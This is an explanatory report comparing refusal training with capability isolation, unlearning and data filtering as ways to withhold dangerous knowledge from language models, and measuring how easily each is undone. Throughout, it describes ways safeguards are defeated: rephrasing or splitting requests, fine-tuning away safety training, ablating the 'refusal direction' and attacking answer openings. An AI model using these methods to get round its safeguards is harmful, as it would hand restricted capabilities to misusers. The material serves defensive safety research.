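# Refusal training and capability isolation: how well each withstands attempts to recover restricted capabilities

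## Two ways to restrict what a model can do

A large language model learns to continue text, and it trains on so much text that it picks up knowledge nobody selected item by item. Some of this knowledge is dangerous in the wrong hands. A developer can withhold it in two ways. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down certain requests but leaves the knowledge inside it. Capability isolation keeps the knowledge out of the model or confines it to a part that can be removed. The two methods differ in how well they withstand attempts to recover the knowledge.

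A restricted capability is the ability to do a certain kind of task, or a body of specialist knowledge, that the developer wants to withhold from some users.

### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous body of text, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the model predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding to users. Post-training takes less computation and more human labour. Developers train the base model on sample conversations and reward the answers that human raters like. Most of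 a model's conversational behaviour, including its chat format, helpful tone and refusals, comes from this stage.

A strong version of this division goes by the name of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. They showed that 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a strong follower of instructions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the idea a definition that one can measure. They take the complexity of a task T at performance level δ, written C(T_δ), to be the length of the shortest program that reaches δ. C(T_δ | θ) is that length when the program may draw on a model's weights θ for free. The information that the model holds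 about the task is the difference between them:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so the team looked for short programs and reported upper bounds. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. Base models could also perform strongly, but reaching their best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude.

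The team did not measure refusals, so the results bear only indirectly on restriction. Still, if knowledge is hard for a model to acquire but easy to access once acquired, a safeguard that only blocks access is probably easy to undo.

The division is not strict, though. Raghavendra and colleagues found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that later training teaches only format. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces one effect of post-training to weights in a model's early layers, where it changed how the model's processing of a question draws on the accompanying text. Pretraining also influences how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four versions of a model went through identical post-training, including 2.15 million conversations,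 and those whose pretraining text had described AI favourably were still better aligned than the baselines.

Comparing restrictions requires only the weaker claim that refusal training neither adds nor removes much of what a model knows about a subject. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has learned it.

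### Five restrictions, from the outside in

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts capability control methods into three layers, according to whether they act on the training data, the learning process, or the system around the finished model. It also distinguishes suppression, which hides a capability, from removal, which erases it.

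Filters on inputs and outputs belong to the system layer. Separate classifier models screen each request and each answer, and block those that look dangerous. The main model's weights do not change, so it retains all its knowledge.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing. This changes the model's weights and the conditions under which it answers, but leaves the knowledge behind the answer in place. The internal change can still be substantial. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the choice of method affects how a model computes a refusal. No method met all their goals at once, which were refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components, preserve general ability and can be corrected with small edits.

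Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. The developer picks a forget set, data representing what the model should lose, and a retain set, representing what it should keep. Further training then lowers performance on the forget set while maintaining it on the retain set. How much knowledge this removes is disputed, and Siddiqui and colleagues cite several studies in which supposedly unlearned material came back.

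Capability isolation starts earlier, while the model is still learning. Text on the restricted subject mainly updates a designated group of parameters, so the knowledge collects there. The developer can later switch off or delete that group, which researchers call excision or ablation. General knowledge stays in the shared weights, along with any restricted knowledge that leaked into them. Isolation doesn't fit neatly into one of the three layers, because it needs both labelled data and a special way of training on it.

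In data filtering, the developer removes text on the restricted subject from the training corpus before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. Everything else stays, including documents the filter missed and adjacent knowledge (legitimate knowledge close to the restricted subject, such as medicine when the subject is virology). Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the developer has to find nearly every relevant document. If the capability turns up anyway, the developer has to train the model again from scratch. Researchers use a model that has never been trained on the restricted data, called a reference model, as the standard for real removal.

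### Getting Lisp back

Suppose a company sells two coding assistants that should not write Lisp, a programming language much rarer than the mainstream ones, but a customer wants them to. One assistant learned Lisp in pretraining and then went through refusal training. The other was pretrained on a corpus with no Lisp. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses Lisp in its experiments as a harmless proxy for a niche or proprietary codebase.

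Direct recovery means going straight at the subject, by asking openly or by retraining on Lisp code. Indirect recovery gets there without doing either. One would expect roughly the following:

| Route | Assistant that refuses | Assistant that never learned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: ask for a Lisp program | Declines, unless the wording slips past its training | Tries, and writes bad Lisp |
| Direct: retrain on Lisp code | Stops refusing, and the old fluency returns quickly | Has to learn the language, at a cost that rises with the fluency wanted |
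| Indirect: train on something unrelated, such as bookkeeping | May stop refusing as a side effect | Gains no Lisp, since it had none to uncover |
| Indirect: put a Lisp manual in the prompt | Gains little knowledge, though the manual may change whether it answers | Works from the manual with its general programming skill |
| Indirect: infer from retained facts | Has no need to | May reconstruct some of the language from its relatives |
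| Indirect: ask for harmless-looking parts | Answers each part from full knowledge | Answers the parts that need only general programming |

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses both sorts of retraining, though to study misbehaviour rather than knowledge. It checks whether an unwanted behaviour returns after training on the data that first produced it, and separately after training on 6,000 examples of general reasoning.

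The indirect routes affect the two assistants differently. Unrelated training and requests in parts mostly threaten the assistant that refuses, while the manual and inference are greater threats to the one that never learned. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss inference as compositional generalisation, in which a capable model may use pieces its developer left in to rebuild what the developer took out. They see it as a reason absolute guarantees are so hard to give. The Lisp example probably makes the danger look worse than it often is, because Lisp has a tiny grammar and shares its ideas with many other languages. A subject that depends on a great many particular facts, or on unwritten laboratory experience, should be harder to rebuild from a manual.

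### Who is in a position to try

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use. A person's ability to recover restricted capabilities depends mainly on whether they can send prompts, request some retraining, or have the weights themselves.

Most users can only send prompts, so they can get around unlearning, excision or data filtering only by supplying text, such as a pasted manual. Content filters and refusals are more vulnerable to prompting because they react to wording. According to the report, users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

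Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through a service. The customer supplies the examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. This can undo refusal training and unlearning, because both work by adjusting weights, and fine-tuning adjusts those weights again. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work in which researchers removed the safety training of a closed model through such a service. The provider can still inspect the examples, keep its filters running and close the account. If it serves a copy without the Lisp parameters, fine-tuning cannot restore them, and the customer has to teach the model Lisp from scratch.

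An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, and anyone who downloads it can do all of this without supervision. Filters offer no protection because nobody can make the holder run them, and *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that they cannot prevent changes to the weights anyway. The holder can also retrain the model without limit to try to reverse refusal training and unlearning. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make the work onerous. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that controlling the training data is the most robust defence for these models, which is plausible because it leaves the attacker with the most to teach the model.

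Developers also cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have the same freedom as someone who downloaded an open-weight model, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public cases of such theft as of December 2025.

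Before releasing a model's weights, a developer using isolation has to delete the isolated parameters, because anyone with the file can switch disabled parameters back on. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a way to leave the capability in. A secret key rearranges a small share of the weights, and only someone with the key can use the capability. Neither fine-tuning the public version on related private data nor knowing up to 90% of the key recovered the capability. But the models were tiny, with 180 and 650 million parameters, and the locked capabilities were language acquisition, instruction following and the recall of made-up facts. Whether the lock would hold for real expertise in a large model is unknown.

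### Why not remove it for everyone

Even if removal is sturdier than refusal, dual use prevents developers from removing every dangerous subject without losing useful knowledge. The knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and the expertise used to secure computer systems also helps people break into them. Roland and colleagues argue that unless developers can give different users different access, they must either deploy a capability and accept the misuse or withhold it and lose the benefit.

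Refusal training lets a model treat different requests differently, but the model cannot verify who is asking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone assembling a harmful answer piece by piece. The model has only the user's own account to go on, which the user can invent. Refusal training therefore turns away legitimate users and helps some dangerous ones, and more training on the text of requests does not tell the model who is asking.

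Siddiqui and colleagues reason in a similar way when they separate capability control from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intent and values. Alignment depends on context, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. They define capability control as setting hard limits that hold in every context. To the objection that a perfectly aligned model would need no such limits, they reply that developers need a backstop for when alignment fails. This is a good argument against relying on refusals alone, but a weaker one for hard limits on dual-use knowledge, because those limits would also restrict vaccine researchers. Their example, detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, is narrow enough to ban outright, but virology as a whole is too broad, and they acknowledge that vaccine development depends on it.

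Roland and colleagues therefore study selective access, borrowing the principle of least privilege from computer security, which grants each user only the permissions that the task requires. Their gold standard is a separate model for each group of users, trained on data filtered for that group. Five capability profiles would take five training runs, which is prohibitively expensive at the largest scale. Their method, GRAM, is meant to achieve the same result in a single run by giving each restricted subject a removable module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, an account of the same research for general readers, describes the aim as limiting dual-use capabilities precisely, while keeping them available to trusted users and leaving all other performance unchanged. The company had not applied the method to any production model and was unsure whether it ever would.

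In cybersecurity, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues from the defenders' side that authorised users should get capabilities that the developer throttles for everyone else, and it suggests unlearning and refusal training as two of the tools for doing this. Checking who is authorised adds friction and reduces privacy, though the friction may be modest. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

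A more basic objection is that removal may be futile, because knowledge in a large model may be too interconnected for anyone to take out the dangerous part without damaging the rest. Researchers call this sharing of representations or parameters entanglement. Roland and colleagues concede that where a restricted capability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, no method may separate them cleanly. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that imperfect removal is still worthwhile, because most realistic adversaries have limited resources and many will be stopped if recovery requires more. If they are right, a safeguard can be worth building even when a determined expert could defeat it, provided that doing so takes enough effort and resources.

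## How recovery is measured

If both coding assistants fail a Lisp test, the company still doesn't know whether either of them lacks knowledge of Lisp. A model can fail because it refuses to answer, because later training has made knowledge that is still in its weights hard to access, or because the knowledge isn't in its weights. The last case is the only one in which someone who wants the knowledge has to teach it to the model again.

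A model can also fail a test of restricted knowledge because the restriction damaged its general abilities. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a four-choice test of knowledge related to hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. One of the unlearning methods they tried lowered a model's biology score to exactly 25%, the score expected from guessing. But the model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge also fell from 82.4% to 28.1%, and it could no longer solve any school arithmetic problems. The team therefore excluded any method that more than halved the original score on at least one of four general tests.

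Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has fully removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. Had it been 1949, the trained weights would have come out slightly different. After complete unlearning they would not differ in any predictable way. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

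Researchers estimate how much knowledge has been removed from a model by trying to recover it. A failed attempt is weak evidence of removal, because a better one may succeed. Deeb and Roger cite a case in which changing the format of the questions recovered supposedly unlearned information. They also note that linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, recover little information from models treated with an unlearning method called RMU, although other researchers have got those models to answer through prompts alone.

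### Why researchers want a reference model

Retraining is a stronger test than prompting, but it can teach a model a capability as well as uncover one it still has. Some researchers count how many training steps a model needs to regain its old score. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline, so it cannot show on its own whether the model had retained the knowledge or learned it again.

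The baseline is a reference model that was never trained on the restricted text, so anything it gains from retraining on the subject is new learning. If a restricted model gains no more from the same retraining, restoring its capability is as hard as training that capability into a model that never had it.

A reference model costs another pretraining run, though, so researchers who alter a finished model usually have to do without one.

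### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Raw losses are awkward to compare because they fall quickly early in training and slowly later, so a small gap between two good models can represent a large difference in training computation.

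The compute ratio converts a loss into a share of a training run. For a model M and a dataset D_i,

CR(M, D_i) = L_i⁻¹(ℓ(M, D_i)) / L_i⁻¹(ℓ(M_BL, D_i))

Here ℓ is the loss on text held back from training, and M_BL is the baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. L_i is the baseline's learning curve, which gives its loss on D_i at each training step. The inverse, L_i⁻¹, gives the step at which the baseline reached a given loss.

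In an invented example, a baseline model trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 2.19 at step 4,000 and 2.00 at the end. A model with its virology module deleted has a loss of 2.19 on the same papers, so its compute ratio is 4,000 / 10,000 = 0.4. Its loss is less than 10% above the baseline's final loss, but that gap corresponds to 60% of the baseline's training steps.

In practice the team records the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fits a smooth curve to the points:

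L_i(s) = A_i (s + s₀,ᵢ)^(−αᵢ)

where s is the training step and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. The curve has no floor, so a model that predicts better than the finished baseline gets a ratio above 1.

Even when a subject is truly removed, the ratio stays well above the theoretical ideal of 0, because general knowledge helps with every subject. When Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and left out certain topics, the models still scored 0.78 on those topics. Without these reference models, nobody could tell that a ratio of 0.78 for a restricted model was as good as never having learned the topics.

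The ratio also doesn't show how much a model knows in absolute terms, because each model is compared with a baseline of its own size, and larger baselines are better at everything. Roland and colleagues found that the ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew, but they caution that the bigger models still knew those subjects better than the smaller ones did. The falling ratio is a good sign for the developer's method, but someone planning to misuse the model will care more about what it can do than about how far it trails an unrestricted model of the same size.

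### Measuring again after retraining

A compute ratio measured right after removal can't distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge, since both raise the loss. Roland and colleagues therefore also retrain a copy of the model on a fixed sample of the restricted subject and compute the ratio again, calling the result "elicited forget". In their main experiments, the sample is 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 0.5 million tokens. They train the copy for up to 200 passes through the sample, stop early if the loss on held-back text stops improving, and use the best loss.

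In the stories experiment, which used a smaller sample, retraining raised the scores of models never trained on the topics from 0.78 to 0.87. It raised the score of a model treated with an unlearning method from 0.84 to 0.98, almost level with the baseline. The rise to 0.87 is roughly what any model would learn from retraining. The gap between 0.87 and 0.98 suggests that unlearning had left some knowledge in the model.

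The authors say this budget represents a limited adversary, and they expect even filtered models to partly recover restricted capabilities with much more data or computation. A good result therefore shows only that a model withstands recovery attempts that use half a million tokens.

### Two shares on WMDP

Jin and colleagues started from finished models, and they measured removal against the original model and against guessing. Let B be the original model's WMDP score in per cent and W the score of the restricted model. The share of above-chance accuracy that the method removed is

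(B − W) / (B − 25)

They then put each model through further training and calculate how much of the removal survives:

(B − after) / (B − before)

The original Qwen3.5 model scored B = 83.2 on biology questions. The table compares RMU with the team's method, REX, which moves hazardous knowledge into parts of the model that the developer can delete.

| | Score before | Score after | Removed, before | Removed, after | Removal kept |
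|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 67% | 8% | 13% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% | 87% | 69% | 80% |

For RMU, the last column is (83.2 − 78.3) / (83.2 − 44.1) = 4.9 / 39.1, or about 13%. For REX, it is (83.2 − 42.8) / (83.2 − 32.4) = 40.4 / 50.8, or about 80%.

The kept share needs to be read together with the share removed, because it can be high even for a method that removed very little. NPO, another unlearning method in the same comparison, only lowered the score from 83.2% to 76.4%, and after the further training the score was 76.0%. By the formula, NPO kept 106% of its removal, but it had removed just 12% of the above-chance accuracy.

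A different problem with the removed share is that it defines complete removal as a score no better than guessing. A reference model trained on plenty of ordinary biology might well use that knowledge to beat the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP. A removed share of 100% could then mean that the method had damaged legitimate knowledge too.

The result also depends on who does the further training. The 80% for REX comes from training the complete model and then deleting the removable parts, which only the developer can do. When the team deleted those parts first and then trained what was left, the score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, and the kept share fell to about 40%. This second test is closer to the situation of someone who downloads the public version.

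### What the recovery budget decides

Every one of these figures depends on how hard the researchers tried. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) is explicit about this. It gives every unlearned model the same small dose of retraining, and it claims only to put the models in order at that dose, since a stronger attempt would recover more from all of them. Other teams chose very different doses:

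| Work | Retraining material | Amount | What counts as the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues | Text on the restricted subject | About 0.5 million tokens, up to 200 passes | Best loss reached |
| Jin and colleagues | General instructions, with life-science material taken out | 250 million tokens | Score at the end |
| Deeb and Roger | Some of the facts in the forget set | 628 questions | Accuracy on the other facts, at the best training setting |
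| *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* | Documents from the forget set | 50 documents, 5 passes, at most 500 steps | Accuracy regained |

Jin and colleagues used nearly 500 times as much text as Roland and colleagues but chose none of it to restore the restricted knowledge, so it is hard to say which test is harsher. A model that keeps 80% of its removal in one test cannot be ranked against a model with an elicited ratio of 0.87 in the other.

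More retraining can change how methods rank, as well as how much capability is recovered. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, two unlearning methods left a Gemma 4 model with nearly equal scores on hazardous biology, at 28.6% and 29.2%. After identical further training, the scores rose to 77.4% and 60.8%, so the method with the slightly better first score held up worse.

A fixed budget is also relatively smaller for larger models trained on more data. Roland and colleagues kept the sample at about 0.5 million tokens while both their models and their training data grew. For the 800-million-parameter model, that was 1.3% of the text it would have read on each restricted subject. For the smallest, with 50 million parameters, it was about a fifth, based on the paper's proportions. Larger models recovered less, but as the authors acknowledge, they also got a relatively smaller sample. Some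 of the apparent gain in robustness may therefore come from the budget.

The retraining data determines whether a test measures direct or indirect recovery. Retraining on the restricted subject tests direct recovery, and the resulting score reflects both what the model already knew and what it just learned. Retraining on unrelated material tests indirect recovery. It teaches the model little about the subject, so a large rise in the score is good evidence that the model still had the knowledge.

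Deeb and Roger found a way to retrain on the subject without reteaching the answers. They take a set of facts that do not help anyone guess one another, apply unlearning to all of them, retrain the model on four fifths and test it on the remainder. If the model now answers questions that the retraining did not cover, the answers must have been in the weights. They report a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

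Both accuracies are measured on facts kept out of retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every tested method that left general performance largely intact. The rate does not subtract correct guesses. For example, if the original model scores 80% on a four-choice test, a model that had lost all the knowledge and guessed would still have a recovery rate of 25 / 80, or 31%. The rate is therefore not closely comparable to the shares that Jin and colleagues use.

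How the model learned the facts matters too. Many experiments fine-tune a model on made-up facts and then try to unlearn them, which guarantees that the facts are independent. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such experiments may overestimate how well unlearning holds for knowledge from pretraining, which is the kind developers want to remove.

Measured recovery also depends on when training stops. A model trained too many times on a small sample starts to memorise it and gets worse on fresh text. A researcher who measures the score at that point, or before the model has finished recovering, will wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone. Using the best score reached during training avoids both mistakes and is closer to what a real adversary would do, since an adversary can keep the best copy of the model.

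Details that researchers rarely report can affect the results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. They studied safe behaviour rather than hidden knowledge, but their finding is a reason to distrust small differences between methods, especially when each method was run only once.

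### Measuring the effort instead of the score

Another approach fixes a target level of performance and measures how small an intervention can reach it. If a tiny intervention produces strong performance, the capability was probably latent, meaning that the model had it but didn't show it until someone brought it out, for example by fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues cite work of this kind by Donoway and colleagues, and a 2025 paper by Hofstätter and colleagues, to explain why they measure again after retraining.

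*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) limits how many of a model's parameters may change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap. Language models have millions or billions of parameters, so most of what fine-tuning achieved on these tasks cannot have required storing much new information.

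A later paper counts information instead. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, and that accuracy can rise afterwards in both cases. They define excess description length as

EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n · L_test(θ*)

The sum runs over n training examples. Each term is the model's loss on an answer y_i to a question x_i just before it trains on that example, and one can read this loss as the number of bits needed to specify the answer to the model. L_test(θ*) is the average number of bits the finished model still needs for a new answer. The difference is the useful information training added to the weights.

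Suppose two models train on 1,000 four-choice questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and finish at 0.5 bits. The first learns what the task requires after ten questions and has a loss of 0.5 bits on each of the rest. Its total loss is 10 × 2 + 990 × 0.5 = 515 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.5 gives an EDL of 15. The second improves steadily and averages 1.25 bits per answer, so its EDL is 1,250 − 500 = 750. Although both models start and finish with the same scores, the difference in EDL reflects how much the second had to learn that the first already knew.

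*Bits That Count* reports this pattern in real models across several families and kinds of task. Bringing out an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example produced most of the improvement. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

One could test a restricted model by comparing its EDL with that of a reference model under the same training. A much lower EDL for the restricted model would suggest hidden knowledge. But EDL depends on the training method, and some safeguards make fine-tuning slow or difficult. Such a safeguard could make the EDL for hidden knowledge as high as for new knowledge. Deeb and Roger raise this problem for counts of training steps, and it probably applies to EDL as well.

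### What WMDP and loss leave out

WMDP is a multiple-choice test in which a model has to recognise the correct answer among four. Someone attempting a real task has no list of options, and has to produce a plan, carry it out over many steps and work out what went wrong. A model could pass the test and be little help with such a task, or fail it and still might be useful to a person who has the specialist facts but lacks general technique. Deeb and Roger also had to filter the WMDP questions before using them, because they found that some draw on the same information and others test skill more than knowledge.

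Loss avoids the problem of answer options, but it averages over every word in a document, and most words in a virology paper are not specific to virology. In individual sentences, Roland and colleagues found that deleting a module raised loss mainly on a few specialist terms and hardly at all on grammar and common vocabulary. An average over the whole text can therefore make a serious drop in expertise look small, and it could also hide the survival of a few important details. Loss also measures the prediction of each token given the correct preceding text, so a model's earlier mistakes don't affect its later predictions as they would in a long task. Roland and colleagues call loss a strong predictor of performance on practical tasks but accept that it may not give a complete picture.

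Both measures also barely detect refusal. A model that declines every question about viruses may still predict virology papers as well as before, and it can pass a four-choice test if the tester only compares the probabilities it gives to the four letters. Researchers who study refusal instead count how often a model complies with requests it should refuse. A compliance rate and a compute ratio have no common scale, so comparing refusal training with capability isolation requires measuring how far each restricted model moves towards the unrestricted one under similar recovery attempts.

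## Experiments on refusal training

### How a model learns to decline

The simplest way to train refusal is to fine-tune the model on requests paired with refusals. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the developer must first be able to recognise unwanted requests. The model then has to generalise to requests it never saw in training, and it sometimes generalises too broadly.

Developers also train on preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns from people's choices and then scores the main model's answers during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. For a request x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

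−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the model gives a response during training, and π₀ is the probability it gave that response before training. The constant β controls how close the model stays to its original behaviour, and the function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If y⁺ is a refusal and y⁻ is the correct answer, the loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the answer, whether or not the model still contains the information needed to answer correctly.

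In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used preference training to teach a model to refuse hazardous questions. They had GPT-4 write questions from the scientific papers that accompany WMDP. For hazardous questions, the preferred response was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected response was the correct answer. They reversed the preference for harmless questions so that the model would also learn when to answer. The training data was half hazardous questions, a quarter harmless questions and a quarter ordinary conversations.

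### What the training changes inside the model

A refusal-trained model's internal activity differs measurably between harmful and harmless requests. Much of the difference lies along a single direction, meaning a particular pattern across the model's internal units. Researchers call this the refusal direction, and it helps cause refusals. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes a standard check in which researchers add the pattern to the model's activity on a harmless request, which should make the model refuse. In four models, suppressing the pattern was enough to disable refusal.

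Other studies have found several features involved in refusal, but Coalson and Hong's results suggest that the extra features don't work as backups. They call this kind of safeguard fail-open, like an electric lock that opens when the power goes out. The weakness is also relevant to attacks that use only prompts. All six kinds of adversarial prompt that Coalson and Hong examined reduced activity along the refusal direction, by as much as 83%.

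Refusal can also depend on the first few tokens of the output. A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so once it has begun to refuse, it easily continues. If the answer begins some other way, the training may have much less influence on the rest. Qi and colleagues described this problem in 2025, and Jin and colleagues cite their work when they call refusal training shallow.

The opening of an answer probably matters more in some models than in others. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1 in Qwen2.5-7B with no added defence. An attack on the opening produced a score of only 0.10, while one attack on the refusal direction produced 0.80.

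In both cases the refusal replaces an answer that the model could otherwise give. After Łucki and colleagues trained a model with DPO, its score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, which is close to guessing. The team could still read correct answers to roughly half of the questions from the model's intermediate activity, so the low score didn't mean that the knowledge was gone. Later stages of processing were overriding answers that earlier stages had produced, and the model can use the knowledge again if the override fails.

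### Training backup mechanisms

Coalson and Hong try to build a model in which no single failure disables refusal. Their training runs in rounds. In each round they find a feature on which refusal currently depends, switch off that feature and all those found earlier, and train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. Since it can't use the mechanisms it already has, it has to develop another. The authors ran ten rounds, and the training loss had two parts:

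L = L_refuse (with the known features switched off) + λ · L_harmless

The first part falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse 5,000 harmful requests. The second penalises any departure from the original model's answers to 4,700 harmless ones, with every feature left on. Without this penalty, the model could succeed by refusing everything. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, the model answered only 40.8% of harmless requests at λ = 0. At λ = 2 it answered 94.5%, but the success rate of attacks rose from 0.1% to 1.8%. The authors chose λ = 1.

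The experiments applied six kinds of adversarial prompt and up to 200 harmful requests to five models that had already been through refusal training. The table gives the attacks' average success rate and the share of harmless requests that each model answered. The "suspicious-looking" requests come from XSTest, a set of harmless questions worded to resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Suspicious-looking requests answered | Ordinary requests answered |
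|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 99.3% → 97.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 98.9% → 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 97.5% → 97.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 97.4% → 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 98.7% → 98.4% |

Accuracy on general tests fell by less than one percentage point in every model. The defense's drawbacks appear mainly in the third column, which is also the noisiest because it is based on 50 requests per model. The second column gives averages, but one kind of attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against the defended Gemma 2 9B. That figure matters more than the 4.6% average if an attacker can try all six kinds of attack.

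The best evidence that the backups are real comes from Llama 3 8B. With all ten known features switched off, the defended model complied with 1% of harmful requests. Another version, trained with only the newest feature switched off in each round, also learned several refusal features, but it complied with 97% of harmful requests once all of them were off.

The new method's advantage over rival defences is smaller than its improvement over the original model. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to refuse while its internal activity is being disturbed, let through 2.1% of attacks on average, compared with 1.6% for the new method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gain in usability was clearer, with the new models answering 88.5% of harmless requests and the LAT models 77.6%.

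### Hiding the refusal signal

Someone who holds a model's weights can edit them to remove refusal, and an edit of this kind depends on finding the refusal direction. INSEP, the method of Brugere and colleagues, trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along that direction. For each layer ℓ, the team measures how far apart the two groups are:

d_ℓ = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless)

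Here m is a group's average activity along the direction, and v is the variance around that average. In an invented example, the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, so d = 16 / 2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8, d falls to 0.16 / 2 = 0.08, and someone looking for the direction has very little to find. Shrinking all the activity wouldn't lower d, because it would reduce the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

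Training could make d small by destroying the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To prevent this, INSEP also trains the model to keep refusing what it refused before, to keep answering what it answered before, and to refuse even after its reply has begun to comply. Refusal then has to rely on something other than the difference along that direction.

The team compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks edited the model's weights, and the fifth targeted the opening of the answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP lowered the average harm score from 0.50 to 0.08, and the score under the most successful attack from 0.85 to 0.17. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stayed at 78%.

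Harm scores can mislead on their own, because a model that produces gibberish or refuses everything is harmless too. LAT brought the harm score of Llama 3.2 1B down to 0.003, but the model then refused 86% of harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities:

(1 − average harm) × (the worst of coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless requests) × (share of the original MMLU score kept, at most 1)

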